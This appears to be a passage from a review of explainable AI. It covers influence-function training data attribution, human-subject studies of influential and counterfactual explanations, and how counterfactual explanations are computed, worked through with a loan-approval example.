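2. The parameters must move until they cancel again. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how strongly the other cases hold the parameters in place. Dividing by this resistance gives the movement: Δθ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
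3. Multiplying the movement by the gradient on the present case gives the change in the loss there.

Together, these steps give

change in loss on the present case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(present case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the present case without z, so z was helpful.

A very simple model predicts the same number for everything, the mean of its training cases. If these are 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on a case is the prediction minus the case's value, which is 5 − 9 = −4 for the 9, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 9 is (1/3) × 1 × (−4), a fall of 1.33 in the prediction. The true fall is 2, since the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is too small because it ignores the extra weight that the remaining cases gain. In this model, the estimate equals (n − 1)/n of the true change,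 so with 1,000 cases it would be almost exact.

Suppose the present case has a true value of 6. The gradient of its loss is 5 − 6 = −1. Removing the 9 should raise the loss by about 1.33, so the 9 helps the prediction. Removing the 4 should lower the loss by 0.33, so the 4 harms it. The 9 has four times as much influence as the 4, even though the 4 is the nearest neighbour of 6.

This example uses the true value of the present case, which a decision-maker doesn't know. In practice, the system has to calculate the loss as if the AI's answer were correct, so a "helpful" case is one that supports that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

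The formula also explains why influential cases are often unusual. Cases that the model fits badly have large gradients, and when a case has unusual features, the other cases do little to constrain the parameters that depend on those features. Mislabelled cases therefore tend to have high influence scores. Koh and Liang gave wrong labels to 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking and correcting the labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

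### What goes wrong in large networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large network, whose Hessian is also too big to calculate exactly. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a small network with 2,616 parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% portions of larger models' training data. For an image classifier, estimates from the best earlier methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with the results of retraining. For a language model with about two billion parameters, the estimates were no better than guessing. Nematov and colleagues describe a dispute over how fragile the estimates are, in which a 2023 study found them less fragile than a 2021 study had.

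Randomness in training is a separate problem. Two networks trained on the same data can give different answers because they started from different random parameters or processed the cases in a different order. This variation can hide the effect of removing one case. Older methods can therefore at best predict how retrained models behave on average. Nematov and colleagues point out that such averages work badly for ambiguous cases, where individual models disagree and decision-makers most need help.

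MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then calculates how each training case's weight affected the answer through every step of training. Its predictions correlated with the results of actual retraining at 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for the language model. But it calculates exactly the same first-order quantity that earlier methods estimate, so it would still give 1.33 for the mean of 2, 4 and 9. It also requires smooth training, in which a small change to a case's weight has a predictable effect, and many standard training methods are not smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that whether the scores are valid depends on how developers trained the model.

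The amount of computation MAGIC needs is another obstacle to using it for everyday advice. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which extends the approach to many cases at once, the calculation for one present case takes about as much computation as training the model. Fixing the randomness may also hide how much the advice depends on it. If the AI would have recommended approval after a different shuffle of the same data, a loan officer has good reason to be cautious about its recommendation to refuse.

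Outliers often do have a large effect, so better estimates do not remove them. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, identified the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 handwritten digits. Only 2,704 different images came up, and on average the model gave their labels a probability of 17%. A decision-maker learns little about any one case from an outlier that appears beside many. Seeing it may lower their trust in every answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

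Their remedy divides each case's influence by how much removing it would change the whole model. This raised the number of different images to 8,582 and their average probability to 93%. In another example, a classifier that guesses the language of a surname correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. Ordinary influence functions returned Russian names that the classifier had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. The adjusted method returned names with the same ending as Vasyukov, such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

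Influential text can be even harder to interpret. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the passages that most supported a language model's factual answer did not state the fact. It also describes a study in which some documents received high influence scores for toxic output partly because of common function words. A person who reads such a document to check an answer may find nothing relevant in it.

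### What practitioners want

Most research on training data attribution has concentrated on improving the estimates and reducing the computation they need. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked what people would use attribution for. They interviewed ten people who worked with AI in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. The six developers spent much of their time finding and correcting faults in data, and saw a use for attribution in that work. The four people who used AI systems without building them were generally not interested in training data, and their main difficulty was knowing how far to trust the system.

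Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded that developers were the main audience. Four people provide weak evidence about decision-makers, especially since two of them used chatbots in human resources. Only one, who worked in health care, used a prediction model. This person was interested in how the system worked but had no time to investigate. They thought useful training cases were those similar to a given case, which describes neighbours more closely than influential cases.

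The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, who investigated one mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring model. The developers could define a relevant training case by the effect of removing it, changing its label or giving it more weight, and could view between one and ten cases. They disagreed on the definition, with 38% of choices for removal, 23% for a changed label and 39% for more weight. But nobody chose to see only one case, and 64% of choices were for ten. Participants said that seeing several cases gave them a better overview of the error and made the scores more reliable.

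The survey participants' preferred definition depended on what they thought had caused the mistake. Those who suspected that the training data lacked variety, for instance, often wanted to add cases. Decision-makers cannot retrain the model, so they have less use for this flexibility. Participants were also told that the AI was wrong, whereas decision-makers have to find that out.

### Three small experiments

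Evidence on how people use influential cases is scarce. Some researchers have used other models in place of people. *FastIF* (2020) measured whether training a second model on influential cases helped it predict the first model's answers, and *LoRIF* (2026) had a language model rate the relevance of the cases it retrieved. Three small experiments tested a total of 62 people, but none reported how often participants accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

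Zhou, Hu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real decision, reported in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*. Their 22 participants, mostly researchers and students, played the manager of a water company. In each task, a model predicted that a pipe would fail within a year, and the participant decided whether to replace it. The screen gave the model's accuracy as 90% or 55%. It also showed the ten training pipes with the highest influence, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither. Any pipes shown came with details such as their age, size and past failures.

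With the 90% model, participants trusted the predictions more when they saw the ten most influential pipes than when they saw none. With the 55% model, the choice of pipes made no significant difference. Participants already knew how accurate each model was, and they trusted the better one more even without seeing any pipes, so this pattern doesn't establish that the pipes helped them judge which model deserved trust. Zhou and colleagues reported trust ratings and bodily signals such as skin conductance, not whether people replaced the right pipes. The result shows that people were more ready to accept a good model's advice, but not whether they could spot its mistakes.

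*DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports the other two experiments. Its method selects influential cases that differ from one another, since the most influential few are often near-duplicates. In the first experiment, 20 people with computer science experience saw influential training images from a clothing classifier and rated how trustworthy the model was. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5 with the varied images and 2.6 with images chosen for influence alone. Both sets apparently described the same classifier, so the choice of examples changed people's trust even though the model's accuracy was the same.

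In the second, 20 other people saw five or ten points on a grid, coloured by the model's answer, and drew the line they thought separated the two classes. The researchers scored each line by how closely its direction matched the true one (1 was a perfect match). With ten points, the average score was 0.99 for varied influential points, 0.39 for the most influential ones and 0.33 for random ones. The most influential cases were hardly better than random ones for understanding the model as a whole. The task used artificial data with only two features, and people had to work out the model's behaviour, not judge whether an answer was correct.

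### Influential cases or plain neighbours?

None of these experiments compared influential cases with plain neighbours, so the claim that neighbours help decision-makers more rests on indirect evidence and argument. The argument is that a neighbour's known outcome is evidence about the present case, while an influential case mainly explains the model. Even learning that the most influential case has a wrong label may tell decision-makers little about whether the AI's advice is right. In the loan example, the AI would still recommend refusal if the most influential borrower were removed from its training data.

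Similar training cases also seem to have some influence on the answer, however. Barshan and colleagues removed single images from a digit classifier's training set, retrained the classifier and measured its loss on 100 test images. Removing the most influential image raised the loss by 0.0106 on average, and removing the nearest neighbour raised it by 0.0048. Removing the image chosen by their adjusted method raised it by about 0.0085. These averages are imprecise, but they suggest that a system can choose more typical cases without losing much influence. For digits, 26–35% of the images chosen by the adjusted method were also chosen by a nearest-neighbour search, compared with 1–3% for ordinary influence functions. For photographs of objects, the overlap was still below 6%.

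Nematov and colleagues also require influential cases to be close to the present one, and they select cases according to the user's purpose. Someone who thinks the AI's answer is wrong sees cases for and against it from both classes, while someone who thinks it is correct sees only supporting cases. This suits a developer who already knows the right answer, but it could reinforce a decision-maker's mistaken first impression, because someone who wrongly accepts the AI's answer would see no cases against it.

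Influential cases have the clearest advantage when an answer depends on very few people. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four young children in the data, three of whom had returned. The model then made many mistakes about other children, and for one of these mistakes, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Developers can use such rankings to find a badly trained model, and a doctor who saw this ranking would also have good reason to doubt the prediction. The child's nearest neighbours might all have been adults, because age was only one of many features used to measure similarity. However, a simpler warning that the training data included only four young children would have been just as useful to the doctor.

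## What research on counterfactual and contrastive thinking predicts

Neighbours, prototypes and influential cases show the decision-maker other cases, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the present one. Supporters of counterfactual explanations draw on decades of work in philosophy and psychology to argue that people already explain events to one another this way. Direct tests with AI are scarcer. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations for AI, of which only 21% included any test with users.

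### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which philosophers call the foil. In an example from Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India has a famine this year and not in other years. Explaining why India has a famine when other countries with a drought do not requires a different cause, perhaps the Indian government's failure to store enough food. Lipton concludes that a good answer gives a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

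Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan may mean "rather than fight on with conventional weapons" or "rather than on North Korea in 1951". An answer to the first question would mention the lives that would have been lost in an invasion, while an answer to the second would mention the risk of nuclear retaliation.

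Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to AI, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Miller concluded that explanations are contrastive and that people expect one or two selected causes, not a complete list. He also found that people are better served by causes than by probabilities when they want an event explained, and that good explainers consider what the listener already believes.

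*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's objection that contrast needs no theory of its own, because traditional theories of explanation can already deal with it. The paper responds on practical grounds that a contrastive explanation is simpler to produce than a full account of a model because it concerns a single case.

The argument from contrast also supports other formats. The feature attribution in the loan example has a foil, the average applicant, although a screen may not mention it. A similar applicant whom the AI approved is also a foil. Lipton suggests that people compare one case with another because they cannot see the same case turn out differently, which they would prefer. Anyone with access to an AI model can do this by changing the application and running it again, but this shows only how the model would respond, not whether the applicant would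 have repaid.

Lipton also points out that it is often unclear what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. The refused applicant, who scored −0.8, would have reached 0 with an income of 56,000, 3.6 years in the job or no late payment, so there has to be some way of choosing which of these the decision-maker sees.

### How people undo events

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, studied which alternatives come to mind most easily. Students read about Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and completed his family's thought "If only...". One group read that Mr Jones had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route. In their first answers, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the time. The other group read that he had left early and taken his usual route. In their first answers,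 8 students changed the route and 16 changed the time.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people prefer "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising, to "uphill" ones, which add something unlikely. No student imagined Mr Jones arriving two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. People don't seem to mentally undo events by replacing one arbitrary number with another. They also tend to change something about the person they are thinking of. Of the students who took the role of the teenager's relatives, 68% imagined the scene without him, compared with 28% of those who took the role of Mr Jones's relatives.

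Kahneman and the psychologist Dale Miller developed these ideas into norm theory in 1986, which holds that an event brings to mind more normal alternatives and that people judge the event against them. Tim Miller's review also covers evidence that people more readily imagine undoing controllable actions and recent events.

By these rules, a loan officer should find it easier to imagine the applicant without the late payment than with another 16,000 of income. The average applicant has no late payments, so removing this one returns the case to normal. However, the easiest change to imagine may not be the main cause. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) describes research in which people named a drunk driver as the cause of a crash but, when they imagined how it could have been avoided, changed the victim's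 route. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only the counterfactual without the late payment could conclude that the late payment mattered most, even though the feature attribution gave more weight to the short time in the job.

### Two possibilities instead of one

Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applied research on human reasoning to AI explanations. Her account, which Celar and Byrne set out in detail, describes the possibilities people think of when they hear an explanation. "The AI refused because there was a late payment" first brings to mind one possibility, in which there was a late payment and the AI refused. "The AI would have approved if there had been no late payment" brings to mind two from the start, the one that happened and one in which there was no late payment and the AI approved.

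Eye-tracking supports this account. People who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both the facts and the alternative, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the facts. Warren and colleagues add that people draw difficult inferences more readily from counterfactuals than from factual statements. An example is reasoning backwards from an approval to the absence of late payments.

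Keeping the second possibility in mind should also take effort. In one study that Warren and colleagues cite, people who reflected on an imagined misfortune produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. In another, people were slower and less accurate at judging whether changing an input would change an AI's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation. The theory therefore predicts that counterfactuals give people more to reason with, but only if they make the effort.

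### Experiments with a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues tested whether these findings apply to AI. Their 127 online participants learned about a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

In the first phase, participants judged 40 people and saw the app's answer after each judgement. One group also saw a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the answer. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new people without answers or explanations. Participants then rated their satisfaction and trust.

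| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the app, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations made about two more correct predictions in every 40 than people who saw only the outcome (p = 0.003). Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw causal explanations, but they were clearly more satisfied and trusted the app more. Much of this gap in ratings seems to come from a dislike of the causal explanations, because counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than the outcome alone on satisfaction or trust. All three groups did poorly, since guessing between "over" and "under" would have been right 50% of the time.

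People predicted more accurately when a case depended on gender or stomach fullness, which had two values each, than when it depended on weight or drinking time, which had dozens. They improved between phases only on the two-valued features. Both patterns appeared in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause them. Warren and colleagues suggest that categorical features are simpler and that designers should prefer them when there is a choice. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports similar conclusions from further experiments with 136 and 211 people.

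The choice of cases may explain part of this advantage. The researchers kept a gender case only if switching the gender changed the app's answer. Under the formula, a woman has a higher blood alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in these cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could get all the gender cases right from gender alone. A similar rule worked for full and empty stomachs. No rule this simple works for weight, because one person of 75 kg may be over the limit and another under it.

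### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with a similar app. Half of the participants saw a drink-driving app, and half saw one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical version used the same numbers and logic with unfamiliar labels. Participants rated how helpful counterfactual or causal explanations were for 16 cases, then judged 16 new cases without advice. Some predicted the app's answer, while others imagined that the case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. In the last two experiments, the app gave the reverse of the correct answers and explanations.

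| Experiment | People | Task | App's answers | Agreed with app, familiar | Agreed with app, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app | Right | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | 173 | Own decision | Right | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app | Wrong | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | 186 | Own decision | Wrong | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the app's decisions any better. In the second, people who had seen counterfactuals made slightly better decisions (p = 0.03). Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful when people make their own decisions, because people use counterfactual thoughts in daily life to plan what to do next.

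In the detailed results, people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to take the risk of driving or handling the chemical, both when it was safe and when it was not. The published confidence intervals imply that they made the right choice about 15 percentage points more often in the safe cases and about 8 points less often in the unsafe ones. They also separated safe from unsafe cases slightly better, because their willingness rose more in the safe ones. Celar and Byrne attribute the pattern to the bad outcome, which appears in the counterfactual when the case is safe and in the causal explanation when it is unsafe. But participants saw no explanations for the cases they decided on, so a general change in willingness may be the simpler account. In a later talk, *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (2024), Byrne also describes evidence that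 counterfactuals can influence choices between safe and risky options.

When the app was wrong, the type of explanation made no significant difference to ratings or decisions, but familiarity with the subject did. People who knew something about alcohol found the explanations unhelpful and mostly decided against the app's reversed logic, while those judging chemicals agreed with it about half the time. An app that is always wrong is an extreme test. These people also had no advice in front of them when they decided, so the experiments measured what people learned from an AI rather than whether they accepted or rejected its advice on a case.

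### Does everyday thinking carry over to AI?

Everyday counterfactuals are mostly about events, such as taking a different route home, whereas AI counterfactuals are about feature values, and many make the kind of arbitrary numerical change that Mr Jones's readers never made. People may still understand a change they would not have thought of themselves. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of counterfactuals depended on the type of feature (p = 0.34), although with about 42 people per group they could have missed a modest difference. Designers can also avoid such changes, for example by using the method proposed in Warren, Smyth and Keane's *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, which builds counterfactuals from categorical features. It would help to know which changes people would suggest for an AI's decisions, but *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified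 Images* notes that very few studies have asked them.

The system may also answer a question the person did not ask. Suppose a classifier labels a bird as an indigo bunting and the user thinks it is a blue grosbeak. A counterfactual that shows what would change the label to lazuli bunting doesn't address the user's doubt. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) therefore proposes comparing the AI's answer with the one the decision-maker would likely have given. It also distinguishes contrastive explanations, which compare two answers, from counterfactual ones, which change the input, though the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers. Even with only two answers, the person may have another contrast in mind. A loan officer who asks why the AI refused an applicant may be comparing that applicant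 with a similar one it approved last week.

A more serious objection is that liking an explanation is no evidence that it improves decisions. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules said they understood the system better, but they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations and tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong. Celar and Byrne reply that preference and accuracy did agree when people made their own decisions. This is weak support because the gain was small, came with a greater willingness to take risks, and disappeared when the app was wrong.

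### Predictions to test

For the design of counterfactuals, the psychology predicts that:

- People will understand a change that removes something unusual more easily than one that adds something unusual or replaces one ordinary number with another.
- Features with few possible values will be easier to learn from than finely graded ones.
- Each additional change will make a counterfactual harder to use, because people have to keep both versions of the case in mind.
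- A counterfactual will help more if it leads to the answer the decision-maker expected than if it leads to some other answer.

The predictions for reliance are less favourable to counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals should take longer to use than causal statements, and they should help less when people are rushed or can skip the explanation. They should improve discrimination mainly among people who know the subject, and mainly when the change reveals something implausible about the AI. For example, a loan officer would distrust a model that would have approved the applicant with one more late payment. But an explanation that the applicant would have been approved with no late payment sounds reasonable whether the refusal is right or wrong. In cases like this, people who like the explanation may accept more advice, which would lower the criterion c and leave d′ unchanged.

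## How counterfactuals are computed and which ones people prefer

Countless changes could get the refused loan applicant approved, so a program that produces counterfactual explanations has to choose one or a few. Most programs look for the smallest change, but their developers must decide how to measure size, and many add conditions, such as that a person could really make the change. Researchers have tested several of these choices on people, mostly in the role of the applicant rather than the loan officer.

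### The smallest change that alters the answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. If x is the present case, x′ the changed one, f the model and y′ the wanted output, the program minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is zero when the model gives the wanted output. The second is the distance between the changed case and the present one. The program raises the weight λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The distance adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread:

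d(x, x′) = Σ |change in feature k| / spread of feature k

Without this division, the result would depend on whether the bank records income in pounds or in thousands. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the median absolute deviation as the spread. Half of the people in the data lie within this distance of the median, and a few very high incomes hardly affect it. But if most applicants have no late payments, this spread is 0 for late payments, so someone has to choose another scale.

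Suppose the spreads are 10,000 of income, two years in the job and one late payment. The applicant scores −0.8 and needs 0.

| Single change | Gain in score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40,000 to 56,000 | 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 | 16 / 10 = 1.6 |
| Time in the job from 2 to 3.6 years | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 |
| Late payments from 1 to 0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 / 1 = 1.0 |

No combination of changes is nearer than the 1.6 extra years, because each unit of distance adds 1 point when used for time in the job, 0.8 for late payments and 0.5 for income. As advice, this counterfactual means waiting about 19 months. The search gets closer to 1.6 years as λ increases. With λ = 1, the program adds 0.6 years, which leaves the score at −0.5. It adds 1.5 years with λ = 10 and 1.59 with λ = 100.

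The advice depends on how the program measures distance. If it minimised the sum of the squared scaled changes, it would recommend about 2,100 more income, 0.85 more years in the job and a third of a late payment less. Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score. With plain squared distances, some counterfactuals gave students an earlier grade average of 8.4 or −1.6, or a race of −0.3, although the race variable allowed only 0 and 1. With the scaled distance above and race restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals changed the entrance score and left earlier grades unchanged.

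### How many features change

Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the present case and the counterfactual. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) treats a low number as a desirable extra, because people can interpret a short list of changes more easily. The psychology research described above similarly suggests keeping the list short.

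A counterfactual with a single change can also seem to explain too little. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes to explanations that named one. It also cites a study in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

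In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared sparsity with people's ratings. Their 167 online participants rated 85 counterfactuals for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. For mushrooms, counterfactuals with more or larger changes tended to score lower on several ratings, including satisfaction, and the researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations between the computed measures and the ratings were positive, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, there was no clear pattern.

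These interpretations may be the wrong way round. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they correlated the raw numbers, a negative correlation means people liked counterfactuals better when they had more changes. Either way, the preference differed between mushrooms and obesity, so the study gives developers no reason to aim for the same number of changes in every domain.

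### Cases that could exist

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed case could exist. A developer can require this by limiting the search to acceptable cases, such as real cases from the training data or cases in regions where the training data are dense. Plausibility matters most for images, where a change too small to see can alter a classifier's answer. Such an image satisfies the formula but explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues therefore argue that it is at least as important for the changed case to be possible as to be close to the original.

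Plausible counterfactuals tend to be farther from the original case than the closest ones. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether they are more useful despite this. In their online game, the Alien Zoo, players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants. More leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players did not know this rule. After every second round, they saw a diet that would have made the pack grow more. One group saw the better diet closest to their own, and the other saw one from the model's training data.

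Players learned more from the closest diets than from diets in the training data, contrary to what Kuhl and colleagues expected. Among the 74 of 100 players who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest diets had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, by about 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, but the difference averaged over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.11). The two groups were about equally fast, good at naming the plants that mattered, and positive about the explanations, so opinions alone would not have revealed the difference in pack size.

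The researchers suggest that players could learn more easily from a diet that differed little from their own last choice, and that a near miss may have motivated them. But the training data were a random sample of all possible diets, so a "plausible" diet was no more realistic than any other. The experiment therefore shows the disadvantage of larger changes but couldn't test whether realism helps. In lending, requiring plausibility would exclude truly absurd cases, such as a 20-year-old with twelve years in the job.

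### Changes a person could make

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the change. An applicant with no late payments is plausible, since most applicants have none, but this applicant cannot erase past late payments. Developers usually turn actionability into rules about single features: place of birth may not change, years in the job may only rise, and the number of past late payments may not fall. In the loan example, these rules exclude the third row of the table, and the remaining advice is to wait. An applicant who cannot wait that long might prefer a counterfactual with one more year in the job and 6,000 more in income, at a distance of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

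Rules about single features fail when one change causes another. Suppose the applicant moves to a new employer to earn the advised 56,000. Their time in the job falls to zero and the score becomes 2.8 + 0 − 0.8 − 3 = −1.0, which is worse than before. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, but reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build. They add that people can also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where an error in one entry need not affect the others.

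Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object that a lender might tell an unskilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. FACE looks for a route of small steps through cases like those in the data:

1. It links each training case to similar ones. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the user can set conditions that remove links to unacceptable changes.
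2. It gives each link a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data along it. In the version that *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) sets out, the cost per unit of length is −log(density).
3. It finds the cheapest route from the present case to one with the wanted answer.

If a direct jump has length 1 and crosses a region with a density of 0.01, its weighted length is 1 × 4.6 = 4.6. A detour of length 1.6 through a region with a density of 0.2 has a weighted length of 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6, so FACE selects the detour. A dense route is only weak evidence that anyone could follow it, because its steps come from different people at one moment, not from one person over time. For example, applicants with one late payment have many close neighbours with none, so FACE would recommend erasing the late payment unless someone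 had removed the links between them.

People seem to care whether they could carry out the changes a counterfactual proposes. Domnich and colleagues analysed ratings from 196 people, each of whom judged 30 counterfactuals. In one, a woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility and trust, with trust defined as the belief that the changes would bring about the promised result. One more point on either six-point scale went with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. The seven rated qualities together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust explained 58%.

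These figures don't prove that a more feasible counterfactual would satisfy people more. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich et al., 2024), which introduced the ratings, reports that ratings of almost all the qualities rose and fell together, probably because people judged each explanation as a whole. Someone who dislikes a counterfactual for another reason may also rate it as infeasible. The study also found that people with a medical background (p = 0.016) or experience of machine learning (p = 0.030) gave different ratings from others, but neither difference would remain statistically significant after correction for the six background characteristics tested.

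### Several counterfactuals or a range of values

A program cannot know everything about a person's situation, so it may do better to offer a choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting the search from several random points and keeping the different solutions. DiCE, the method introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), makes variety part of the objective. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) writes the quantity that DiCE minimises as

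Σ [loss(x′) + λ₁ × d(x, x′)] − λ₂ × det(K)

The sum runs over all the counterfactuals in the set, and the loss is high for those that fail to change the answer. K is a table of the similarities between the counterfactuals. With two counterfactuals, its determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity, so it is close to 1 if they differ greatly and 0 if they are identical.

Suppose similarity is 1/(1 + distance), λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 1. One possible pair of options is 1.6 more years in the job or 16,000 more income. These are 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 apart, so s is 0.29 and the determinant is 0.91. Another pair is 1.6 more years, or 1.5 more years and 1,000 more income. These are only 0.15 apart, and the determinant is 0.24. Every option reaches a score of exactly 0, so the loss is the same for both pairs. The remaining terms come to 0.5 × 2.4 − 0.91 = 0.29 for the varied pair and 0.5 × 1.65 − 0.24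 = 0.58 for the similar one. DiCE therefore chooses the varied pair, although its options are farther from the applicant on average.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who saw several counterfactuals understood the system better than people who saw one. An ordinary counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as 3.6 years in the job. VanNostrand and colleagues tested counterfactuals that give ranges instead. One might specify an income of 40,000–50,000, 3.6–6 years in the job and at most one late payment, with a guarantee that the model approves every application that meets all three conditions.

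The 252 online participants each took the role of a loan applicant and saw either points or ranges, presented as a table of numbers, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions about which change would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application had the least room to change before the loan would be denied. Participants who saw ranges answered an average of 9.2 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for those who saw points. The ranges group also felt that they understood the system better and gave more confident answers. The format had no clear effect on understanding, but participants who saw number lines took about six minutes to answer the questions, while those who read sentences took about eight.

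Part of the advantage of ranges comes from the questions participants were asked. A range shows whether an application inside it will succeed, whereas a point shows this only for an application that matches it exactly. Many participants who were shown points assumed that an application closer to the point was more likely to succeed, which isn't always true. Few real applicants will match a counterfactual exactly, so the extra information in ranges is likely to be useful outside the experiment too.

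### Computed measures and people's ratings

Developers mostly compare counterfactual methods by measures that a program can compute, such as sparsity and distance. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether seven of these measures tracked people's ratings. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score", which compares the changed case's distance from its new class with its distance from other classes, correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality (r = 0.31). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. Combining measures helped little. Even the best kind of model was on average less accurate than guessing the mean rating for every counterfactual, and adding more than three or four measures tended to make predictions worse.

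Each dataset contributed only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, enough to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations within each dataset. All the counterfactuals came from a single method, so they may have differed too little on some measures. Still, a measure that could replace human judges should have correlated strongly with their judgments, and none did so consistently.

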